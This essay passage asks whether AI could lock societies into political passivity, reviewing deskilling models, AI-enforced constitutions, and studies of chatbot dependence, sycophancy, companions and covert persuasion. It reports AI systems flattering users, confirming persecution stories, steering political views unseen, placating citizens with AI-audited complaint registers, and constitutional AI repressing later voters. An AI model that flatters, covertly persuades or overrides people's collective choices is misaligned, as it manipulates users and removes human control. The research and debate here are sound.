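An institution that delegates everything and leaves its own capacity unused loses 17 percent of what remains each year, which leaves about 6 percent after fifteen years and 2 percent after twenty. Sahoo puts the point of no return at fifteen to twenty years, after which rebuilding would cost so much more than letting the AI carry on that no institution following its incentives would pay for it. Sahoo doesn't say how much capacity remains at that point. The last column below assumes 10 percent, and that the institution delegates everything from the start.

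| Yearly loss from delegation | Yearly loss from disuse | Sahoo's point of no return | Years until 10 percent is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 40–50 years | about 45 |
| 8% | 9% | 15–20 years | about 12 |
| 15% | 15% | 8–12 years | about 6.5 |

The dates therefore depend almost entirely on the assumed rates. Sahoo accepts this but argues that the point of no return is robust, since it appears at every rate tested. It does so because the bracketed term in the equation can never be greater than 1. Capacity can therefore stay level or fall but never recover, and any steady level of delegation eventually reduces it to almost nothing.

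With a term for training added to the equation, capacity levels off instead of falling toward zero. If the institution trains enough people each year to restore 5 percent of its original capacity, and losses stay at 17 percent, capacity settles at 0.05 / 0.17, or about 29 percent. Even 2 percent a year would keep it just above 10 percent. Sahoo reports that the most ambitious reforms, including protected budgets and compulsory human deliberation, would let capacity recover, but the published equation cannot produce a recovery.

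The evidence for the rates is weak too. Sahoo says that complex cognitive skills decline by 10 to 20 percent a month without practice, but cites an article entitled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". In a check against American budgets, Sahoo equates the $150 billion spent on prevention in 2007 with about 86 percent of federal spending, which was around $2.7 trillion that year. The model is a clear statement of the worry, but its dates deserve little weight.

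Independently of the equation, Sahoo suggests that governments might set up formal registers where citizens can challenge AI decisions, and that these could make people accept further delegation. Citizens would see that their complaints are recorded but not notice how rarely one succeeds, or that the auditors are also AI systems.

### Could people relearn what they had lost?

This argument doesn't show that the loss of skills is permanent. Poland had no independent trade unions for more than thirty years before Solidarity formed in 1980, yet around ten million people joined it within about a year. AI tutors could make relearning even faster. *Brainrot* (2026), which warns about deskilling and addiction, also proposes AI feedback that would strengthen users' memory, attention and critical thinking. But Polish workers could begin with a strike because the state depended on the shipyards and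 mines they ran. People without such leverage would have to relearn politics with much less to bargain with, so losing both leverage and skills would be worse than losing either alone.

A parliament that can no longer write a budget might not have to relearn very much, because it can still ask its AI systems for a different one, just as a minister who can't design a bridge can order one. Its members would need enough skill to check that the new budget does what they asked, which is much less than they would need to write it themselves. This only helps if the AI systems accept new instructions.

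### Stable rule

Following an argument by Finnveden and his co-authors, MacAskill describes how a government could build AI systems that refuse such instructions. It would first train an AGI to understand a constitution and give it the goal of enforcing that constitution. The AGI would then run the country, or the government would build police and military AI systems that obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. Keeping copies of the AGI in several places would protect it from destruction. As working versions learned and changed, officials or other AI systems could reload the original and check that the newer ones still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

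Human institutions drift partly because their founders die and later officials read the rules differently. An institution of this kind would not drift for those reasons. A single country could set one up without controlling the rest of the world. Two countries could also bind each other this way by treaty if each could verify what the other's AI systems were built to do.

New generations are another source of change that AI might remove. If people stopped ageing, a ruler could hold power indefinitely, and so could a majority of voters who liked things as they were. MacAskill also expects people to be able to choose what the beings they create will want, certainly for AI systems and perhaps eventually for children. His imagined dictatorship gets its loyal population this way. Even without a dictator, each generation could give its own moral views to the next, and younger people would stop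 rejecting parts of what their parents believed. Adults might also make their own beliefs unshakeable, for example to prove their loyalty to a party.

Parents who want happy children might also choose easily satisfied ones, though this possibility goes beyond MacAskill's argument. The parents wouldn't be trying to end politics, but if a country were full of such children, its people might seldom ask for anything new.

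The AI-enforced constitution would be a soft form of lock-in only until people tried to change it. Citizens might adopt it by a large majority because they liked their lives and wanted to protect them. If their grandchildren then voted to repeal it, the AI would have to stop them, which would be overt repression.

These technologies are also the most speculative part of the argument that soft lock-in would last. Nobody can yet give an AI system exactly the goals its developers intend and be confident that it will keep them in situations they didn't foresee. Nobody can choose a child's political temperament either. MacAskill isn't confident that these events will happen. He estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

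### Complaints that people never share

The idea that personal AI agents could prevent shared grievances is conjecture based on Granovetter's and Kuran's models of protest, not on evidence about what such agents do.

Suppose a faulty rule overcharges 1,000 households for rent. Without AI, 5 percent of them complain in public, and those 50 households might find each other, call a meeting and get the rule changed. Now suppose every household has an AI agent that spots the error and disputes it with the landlord's agent, and 900 households get their money back the same day. If 5 percent of the remaining 100 complain in public, that is only five households. A campaign that needs 20 households to start never does, and the rule stays in force for future tenants.

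These tenants complained and won, and most are better off than they would have been. Nobody silenced them, and they still use the housing service, unlike the parent who replaces a bad school with an AI tutor. But they didn't learn that their neighbours had the same problem, and they got no practice in working together. After thirty years of this, a town with many satisfied tenants might have nobody who had ever chaired a meeting.

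The same agents could easily help people act together instead. An agent that noticed the error could ask its user's permission to contact the other 999 households, and they could have a joint claim within hours. Large numbers of individual claims can also force a company to change its rules. In 2021 Amazon dropped its requirement that customers use private arbitration, after lawyers had filed more than 75,000 separate claims against it. The outcome would depend on who builds the agents, what privacy law allows, and whether companies can demand confidentiality in settlements.

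Many grievances also have no individual solution. An agent can recover one person's rent, but it can't get her a different foreign policy, cleaner air or a parliament that writes its own budget. At most, this route could remove the everyday complaints through which people have often learned to organise.

### With a ruler and without one

In some versions of these routes, a ruler buys acquiescence, while in others nobody intends the result. A ruler can pay when unrest appears, as King Abdullah did in 2011, and use the calm to secure his position. But this lasts only as long as he wants to keep paying, and people know whom to blame when something goes wrong.

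Kulveit and colleagues stress that people could lose their say in important decisions without anyone planning it. AI companies lobby against regulation to protect their profits, governments compete to develop AI, and people who love their AI companions try to reduce the stigma around such relationships. Each group has ordinary reasons, but together they could produce that result. A society whose politics stopped changing in this way would have no tyrant to overthrow and no one who could end the condition by changing their mind. But it would also have no one whose job was to prevent change, so if a bored generation started a new party, nobody would be working to make it fail.

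Such a condition therefore seems more likely to begin through drift, but more likely to become permanent under a ruler. Both could also happen in one country, which might drift for fifty years until someone noticed that the public had lost the means to resist and took power with very little force.

### Would people fight back?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded limits on AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than weavers could. Jedlička thinks the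 expectation of advanced AI could cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives, and calls this a "social singularity".

This is a good objection to any account in which people just watch their influence disappear. But the protesters in these examples were mostly defending their livelihoods, whereas people in the comfortable country still have an income after AI has taken their jobs. Jedlička allows for this difference by predicting organised conflict if redistribution or protected jobs do not make up for the losses. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the transition than to the comfortable society itself. People would probably lose their jobs before they were offered generous support, and a revolt in between might stop the whole process. A revolt might also win the payments that later keep people quiet, much as pressure from socialists helped to produce Bismarck's social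 insurance.

Jedlička also points to reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. Some people might come to resent AI systems that look after them as a parent would, while others grow attached to them, and the two groups could become political enemies, which would keep politics from going quiet. But people react to a threat only if they notice it, and someone who hands over one small task a month may never feel that she has lost anything.

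Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt broke out with little warning. A failed revolt might strengthen the existing order for decades or permanently. If so, unrest would not necessarily prevent lock-in, although lock-in that depended on crushing a revolt would no longer be soft.

### Insecure rulers and rival states

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. Hostile AI agents can attack them from abroad, however strong their police are at home. A state can't frighten or jail a hostile agent as it can a dissident. It can't count on an agent's loyalty to the nation or the party either, because the agent would only be simulating loyalty. Competition over AI also exposes these states to the booms and busts of the world economy while making many of their citizens redundant. A government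 that justifies itself by economic growth could then face a slump and many angry, unemployed people.

The points about punishment and loyalty matter less if developers learn to build AI systems that reliably obey. Kulveit and colleagues note that such systems would suit a ruler better than human officials, who take bribes, build their own power bases and sometimes refuse orders. The point about redundant citizens matters less if the state provides for them well, although a slump that interrupted this support could be dangerous for the same reasons that cuts have been. Even if Veitch is right, a ruler's insecurity doesn't help citizens much, because rulers might lose control without anyone else gaining it. Veitch, who compares applying the law to autonomous AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse, thinks democracies can't hold it to account either.

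Competition between states is a more general reason to expect change. A country that stopped changing might fall behind its rivals, and its citizens could see that people elsewhere lived differently. MacAskill agrees that competition has been a source of change, but describes two ways it could end. One power might dominate the world, or defence might become so much easier than attack that no country could conquer another. He thinks this defensive advantage could become permanent if people settled other star systems that were each easy to defend.

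Until then, competition would probably push AI adoption forward. According to Kulveit and colleagues, countries that keep relying on people for defence, economic development or regulation may lose out to countries that give more power to AI. Competition could therefore keep changing which governments are strong while reducing ordinary people's influence in all of them. It threatens citizens' comfort more than it threatens AI rule, because a state can't use the resources it spends on flats and clinics to compete with other states.

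Differences between countries are better evidence against a worldwide lock-in. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If ten independent blocs each had an even chance of staying unchanged for a century, the odds of all ten doing so would be about one in a thousand. But real blocs would not be fully independent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that most countries can't train the most advanced models, so their governments may import another country's values along with its AI. Open models that each country can adapt would reduce this risk, but many governments may accept the supplier's defaults because it is easier.

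### AI on the citizens' side

AI might also make it much easier for people to act together. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how Taiwan dealt in 2024 with advertisements that impersonated public figures. The government brought 447 randomly selected citizens together in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens wanted platforms to be liable for unsolicited deepfakes, labels on unsigned advertisements, and slower connections for services that refused to comply. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94 percent within a year. Their draft also cites a 2024 experiment by Michael Henry Tessler and others in which people preferred group statements written by an AI mediator to those by human mediators.

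This is a serious problem for the argument from lost capacity. Citizens with no experience of organising could find common ground in an afternoon, and an AI adviser could explain a budget to anyone who asked. But the Taiwanese case began with a problem that people wanted solved and a government willing to ask them about it. It shows that AI can help people succeed when they already want change, but not that it makes contented people more likely to try.

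Participation can also lose its value when it takes little effort. Officials have often treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that its author cared. If AI writes a million such letters, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue, an agency can neither read them all nor tell how strongly anyone feels, even if a real person sent each one. The agency may then restrict who can comment, which would most hurt people with the least time and money. Random selection, as in Taiwan, avoids much of this problem because the number of participants stays fixed.

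MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want AI tools for collective decision-making to be in wide use by the time AI begins to speed up research dramatically. Slow-moving institutions may not have time to adopt the tools after that. A comfortable society would have another reason not to wait, because people who have already stopped taking part in politics are unlikely to ask for better ways to take part.

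## What do present AI systems do to people's independence and politics?

The arguments about lost leverage and lost skills mostly concern AI systems that do far more of society's work than today's systems do. But hundreds of millions of people already ask chatbots what to write, whom to believe and what to do next. If people tend to give up their own judgment when a machine makes that easy, there should be some sign of it by now.

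### Dependence in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such signs in 1.5 million consumer conversations with the AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at the time for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had earlier worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might pressure her into ranking economic needs above nature when she otherwise wouldn't. Or, short of time, she might ask it to write her public comment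 and submit something that doesn't express her view.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person values, so the researchers measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these results. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For actions, asking for advice on minor decisions while keeping the final say is mild, regularly handing over significant decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. Anthropic published these approximate rates:

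| What the AI might distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

In severe cases, Claude confirmed some users' stories of persecution, told others that their partners were "toxic", and wrote romantic messages that people sent word for word. But the milder delegation in the bottom row may matter more for soft lock-in, because Tocqueville worried about people who hand over many small decisions, not about a few who hand over everything. Delegation is the rarest category among the severe cases but the most common among the moderate ones.

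Claude seldom pushed people into this. They asked it what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepted the answer. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software, the most common subject. In about one conversation in 5,600, there were signs that someone had done something that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. The true rate is probably higher, because people who regret a message don't always tell Claude.

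Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. A shift towards riskier subjects can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those subjects. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Users may also have had fewer simple errors to report as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample.

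Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to other conversations. Their ratings fell below average when they had apparently acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts and regretted it. People who had come to believe something false, and apparently acted on it, still rated the conversation highly. This matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, and found that overall it neither encouraged nor discouraged disempowering answers.

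The ratings are rough. More than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every mild case as moderate would pass it.

### What the rates leave out

A rate per conversation is a poor guide to how many people are affected. Suppose every user had one conversation a day. If severe belief distortion struck at random, about a quarter of users would experience it within a year. If it instead recurred every week in the same people, about half a percent would. The study could not distinguish these possibilities because it did not track individuals across conversations.

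There is also no comparison with life before chatbots. Someone who regrets letting Claude write her break-up message might once have let her sister write it and regretted that too.

A more basic limitation is that a society could drift into soft lock-in without any conversation that Opus would rate above "none". Suppose fifty residents of a town used to read the council's budget, argue about it and go to the meeting. Now a chatbot gives each of them a clear, accurate summary, and they all decide to stay at home. No residents attend the meeting any more, even though their beliefs are true and their choices are their own.

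The definition leaves out most of what would matter for soft lock-in. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by her own values or act on them. Someone who understands that she can't change her country's institutions may count as fully empowered, because the definition doesn't require the world to fit her values. Sharma and colleagues state these exclusions openly, and the exclusions are reasonable for a study of single conversations. But neither a disempowerment rate of zero nor a high rate of bad romantic advice would show whether a society could still change course.

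### Accepting answers without checking

Experiments can give better evidence of cause and effect. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles, many with a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some questions and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even when they had made mistakes.

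Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in an experiment with 359 people, those who consulted a chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong advice 79.8 percent. Paying people for correct answers and telling them after each question whether they were right improved their performance, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which may make it sound worse than it is. If people gain 25 points when the AI is right and lose 15 when it is wrong, access to it helps on average as long as it is right more than 37.5 percent of the time. Current models do far better than that on most puzzles, so trusting them without checking is often sensible.

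Checking AI advice is harder in politics because many questions have no agreed answer, and the advice may concern the AI system itself. A parliament that leaves its budget to AI still has to check the result. If members missed four out of five errors, as these participants did, their power to order a different budget would matter much less. Legislators have advisers and more time than people solving puzzles online, but those advisers may be using the same AI.

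### Flattery

Chatbots also tend to tell people they are right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51 percent of Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be wrong.

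The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

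The evidence for dependence is what people said they would do after one conversation. The comparison was with a chatbot that took the other side rather than a neutral one, so the criticism may explain part of the difference. Flattery also doesn't necessarily make people politically quiet. Someone who has just heard that her landlord is entirely to blame may be more likely to complain, but she might find it harder to organise her neighbours, since that involves listening to people who disagree with her and sometimes admitting a mistake.

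### AI companions and time with other people

The evidence from East Germany suggested that protest depended more on personal ties than on television. AI companions could therefore affect politics by taking up time that people used to spend with each other, even if nobody discussed politics with an AI companion.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran trials with 3,534 British adults. They adjusted a model internally to make it warmer or colder. The warmest versions joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings. About 2,000 participants talked to the model every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had one conversation. At first people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points.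 Yet people with the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in having an AI companion in future, and their emotional and social health was no better.

Across all versions of the AI, 23 percent of participants came to want it more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person responded this way. These participants resemble the students who used TikTok but would have paid to be rid of it, except that the participants' attachment grew without pressure from friends. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and typical models released in 2025 were fairly close to that level.

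Studies of loneliness disagree, partly because they cover different lengths of time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports that only interacting with another person brought relief comparable to that from an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, adds that the companion helped more than watching YouTube did. But it also describes a study in which daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with an AI.

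Results over longer periods are less favourable. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so growing loneliness may have led to heavier use. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less, but the study had no comparison group that used no chatbot, so the cause of these changes is unknown.

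*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with their companions spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak, and the study measured all three at the same time, so it can't show that involvement with the chatbot came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found some evidence of influence in both directions. Greater chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, the study found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

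AI companions may well be replacing some human contact among heavy users, but the effect looks small so far. None of these studies measured whether people stopped going to union meetings or talking to their neighbours about the rent.

### Does AI make people less politically active?

Researchers have studied AI's power to persuade much more than its effect on how often people vote, petition or protest in ordinary life. The persuasion experiments are still useful because they show how chatbots could affect political activity if someone used them for that purpose.

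Present AI systems can increase political action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI models argue for real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. The conversations lasted about seven minutes. To sign, people then had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. The AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about something non-political.

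The effect occurred mainly among people who already agreed with the petition. Hirschman described citizens who care about an issue but leave the effort to others, and a short conversation seems to have moved some people like this to act. An AI adviser that reminded people of causes they believed in could therefore counteract political passivity. But Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have these conversations, and signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a strike.

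Politics may hardly come up in everyday use of AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People had four weeks to get used to the chatbot. It then began arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income, but only when the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose this policy partly because it touches on jobs, money and AI itself.

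Eight weeks of this hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant effect. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, the shift was about 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single open conversation about the policy shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and the vote by 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion failed mostly because it had few opportunities. After five weeks, only a third of the people it targeted had been in a conversation that mentioned a basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but the share rose to only 60 percent. On average, the subject came up in two or three of the roughly 80 conversations that each person was paid to have.

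This suggests that covert steering by an AI company is harder than many people feared, at least on a minor issue and over two months. But a chatbot that users consult about every political decision would have many more chances to steer them. The result also fits what Markus Prior found with cable television, which made it easy for people who prefer other things to avoid politics. Still, about 13 percent of eligible voters used a chatbot for political information before Britain's 2024 election, according to researchers at the UK AI Security Institute. In an experiment, the researchers also found that people learned about as much from chatbots as from searching the web.

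### Would people rather have AI decide?

In 2021 researchers at IE University in Spain asked people in eleven countries whether they would replace some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. About half of the Europeans said yes, including two-thirds of Spaniards, while most Britons and Americans said no. The survey predates ChatGPT, so respondents were judging an idea rather than a product. More recently the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that surveys people around the world about AI, found that respondents tended to trust their chatbot more than their elected representatives.

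These answers may reflect contempt for politicians more than confidence in AI. Someone who prefers an algorithm to her member of parliament might also prefer a judge, a business executive or a lottery. People can also trust a chatbot's advice without agreeing that nobody should be able to overrule it. A better question for soft lock-in would be whether people want to keep the power to take a decision back from an AI, even when they expect it to decide well.

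Governments have begun using AI without settling that question. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over public contracts to prevent corruption. Opposition members protested in parliament. Humans kept the legal authority in both countries, but the other councillors in Porto Alegre could not object to the AI's role because they didn't know about it.

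AI can also help people press their own demands, as it did in Taiwan's online assembly. Participants preferred the statements of Tessler's AI mediator to those of a human mediator 56 percent of the time. This advantage is modest, but an AI mediator could serve thousands of groups at once. Weixin Liang and others estimate that by late 2024 AI had helped write about 18 percent of the text in complaints to the American consumer finance regulator. Minkyu Shin and Jin Kim found that complainants who seemed to have used AI were more likely to receive compensation. So far, AI seems to be helping people complain rather than suppressing their complaints. But most of these complaints are about one person's bank account, and winning one doesn't teach people how to run a campaign.

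### Opposition to AI now and later

AI is currently a source of political conflict, and the American public seems too uneasy about it to be on the verge of political passivity. Political Wire reported in November 2026 that American voters had sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Half also expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

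It is less clear what this opposition predicts. People who campaign against data centres often object to higher electricity bills, noise and local water use. They may not object to AI itself, and a company could satisfy many of them by building elsewhere or paying for its own power. Unease also doesn't stop people from using AI. About six in ten Americans told Pew that they interacted with it at least several times a week.

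Opposition to something new often fades once people have lived with it. Only about a third of Stockholm's residents supported a congestion charge just before the city tried one in 2006. A narrow majority voted to keep it later that year, and within five years about two-thirds were in favour. Drivers could see that the traffic had improved. AI services with equally obvious benefits might win people over in the same way, and the children of those who campaigned against them may not understand why their parents objected.

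However, people who depend on an automated system can still fight it. In August 2020 an algorithm lowered almost 40 percent of the A-level grades that teachers in England had predicted. Students needed those grades for university, and they protested. The government dropped the algorithm within four days. In Australia, an automated scheme called Robodebt wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients of owing money. Many of them were poor and still relied on the agency that was pursuing them, yet they collected each other's stories online and went to court. In 2020 the government agreed to refund them.

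Both systems used fairly simple formulas and harmed many people in the same way at once, so the victims could easily recognise a common grievance. An AI system that treated each person differently would give its victims less to organise around.

Dependence can also lead people to defend AI. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who had grown attached to it protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Like the residents of Marienberg with their satellite dish, they acted to keep what they had.

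## If people are content, what is wrong with it?

If AI systems kept a society comfortable and quiet for centuries, that wouldn't necessarily mean anything had gone wrong. People who like their flats, their clinics and their free evenings might reasonably doubt that they need rescuing.

### The case for leaving contented people alone

If a society is good because the lives in it go well, then one where nearly everyone lives well is good, and it does more good the longer it lasts. On this view, lasting contentment is no more a trap than lasting health. Earlier generations went on strike for shorter hours, medical care and decent housing. If their descendants have all three and no longer strike, the reason may be that the strikes worked.

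The comfortable country can also be defended without a theory of welfare. Suppose its citizens know how AI systems govern them, have heard the case against this arrangement, and still prefer it after thinking it over, and that anyone who disagrees can move to a country with different institutions. Its government would then have better evidence of consent than most governments have today, since few people ever agreed to the constitution they live under.

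Citizens would not have to understand the systems' reasoning either. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, much as a patient can have good reason to take a drug she doesn't understand. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) is mostly sceptical of rule by superintelligent AI but considers Raz's account the most promising way to justify it, because people would only need to judge the AI's track record.

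Anyone who calls the country a trap claims to know what thirty million people need better than they do. Acting on that claim might mean making the clinics worse, or making people go to meetings, for the sake of a freedom they don't miss. Political philosophers are also unusually fond of politics and may mistake their own taste for a human need. Calling the country a "desired dystopia", to use Ord's label, does not answer this defence, because the label already implies that the contented people are mistaken.

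### Sour grapes

Contentment is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong if people have adjusted their wishes to what they can get. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), calls such wishes adaptive preferences. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants finds no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, since he doesn't want them. But the only reason he doesn't want them is that he is convinced he can't have them. Elster also considers the extreme case in which people adapt to anything. Every policy would then satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not help anyone choose between policies.

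Applied to the comfortable country, the argument needs three premises:

1. Citizens believe that government by humans is no longer possible.
2. They prefer AI administration because of that belief, and not because they have compared the two.
3. A preference with this origin is a poor reason to leave things as they are.

The second premise is hard to establish, since people might prefer AI administration because it works. The third is also open to dispute. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad. Someone who loses her hearing may give up concerts and come to love gardening. If she knows how this happened and is glad of it, there seems little reason to discount her love of gardening. Elster objects to a process that changes the fox's preferences without his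 awareness, which is different from deliberately learning to want less, as a Buddhist might.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea of adaptive preferences to people in much worse conditions. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she described women in a desert area of southern India who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but who had not protested before a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates the objection raised by Nussbaum and Amartya Sen from Elster's objection that such preferences are not autonomous. Nussbaum judges a society by what people are able to do and be. Her list of central capabilities includes taking part effectively in political choices, as well as health and shelter.

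The comfortable country would do well on most of that list. Low turnout would not count against it, because Nussbaum cares whether people have a real opportunity, even if they don't use it. It would fail only if a citizen who tried to take part could no longer have any effect.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development and feminism, warns outsiders against dismissing what people say they want. In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, she notes that it has become common to describe women in the global South as unable to make decisions or imagine other futures. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational and unconscious. She applies the term only to preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that formed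 in conditions bad for flourishing, and that people might give up after scrutiny and in better conditions.

Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that someone making the best of a bad situation is getting what she wants. They overlook the trade-offs that others impose, as when a woman risks HIV infection because she could lose her husband's income and her physical safety if she angered him. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

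Defenders of the comfortable country could make the first mistake, just as its critics could easily make the last. For example, a citizen may support AI administration because she expects the clinics to close without it, and would switch to human government immediately if they could stay open.

Most of these citizens don't have adaptive preferences by Khader's definition, because they live in good conditions. A critic could reply that basic flourishing includes self-government, but whether it does is the point in dispute. The sour-grapes objection is therefore much weaker when people are comfortable than when they are deprived. It still applies if people like AI administration only because they have no alternative, and the remedy would then be to give them one.

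### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican idea of freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he recalls the Roman image of a slave with a kind master. The slave may do as he pleases all day, but he is unfree because he has a master.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, calls this condition domination. An agent dominates a person if it can interfere more or less at will in her basic liberties, the choices that matter most for living well in her society. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening any of these. Domination does not require the agent to use this power or the person to know about it. If an employer could have dismissed a worker for her opinions, she was unfree at the time, even if she felt secure and learned of the employer's power only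 years later.

If Pettit is right, we can't defend the comfortable country by pointing out that its people are content. But his argument gives a reason to object to the country only if the AI systems, or the people who control them, have the power to interfere in people's choices, if nothing adequately checks that power, and if living under it is bad even when nobody uses it.

Someone can accept the last of these without sharing Pettit's idea of freedom. Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, defends a liberal idea of freedom but agrees that even a benevolent master who seldom interferes harms a slave by lowering the quality of his freedom, if not the quantity. Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit's paper discusses, holds a view more favourable to the comfortable country. He grants that being under another's power may be objectionable, but thinks the clearer evil is being inferior to another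 person. He thinks it makes no sense to rank an individual below a collective body such as a state, although she can be inferior to the officials who run it. Presumably it makes no sense to rank her below an AI system either. So people might have less to complain about under AI administration than under a class of human officials, as long as no small group controlled the AI. Kolodny also thinks that unequal power is less objectionable when people can easily escape it, which counts in favour of open borders.

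Pettit replies with the example of the marriage in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. If inferiority were the whole problem, Torvald could solve it by being entirely well-meaning, and Nora would have much less need for the law to change. That seems a good reason to care about Torvald's power as well as his attitude.

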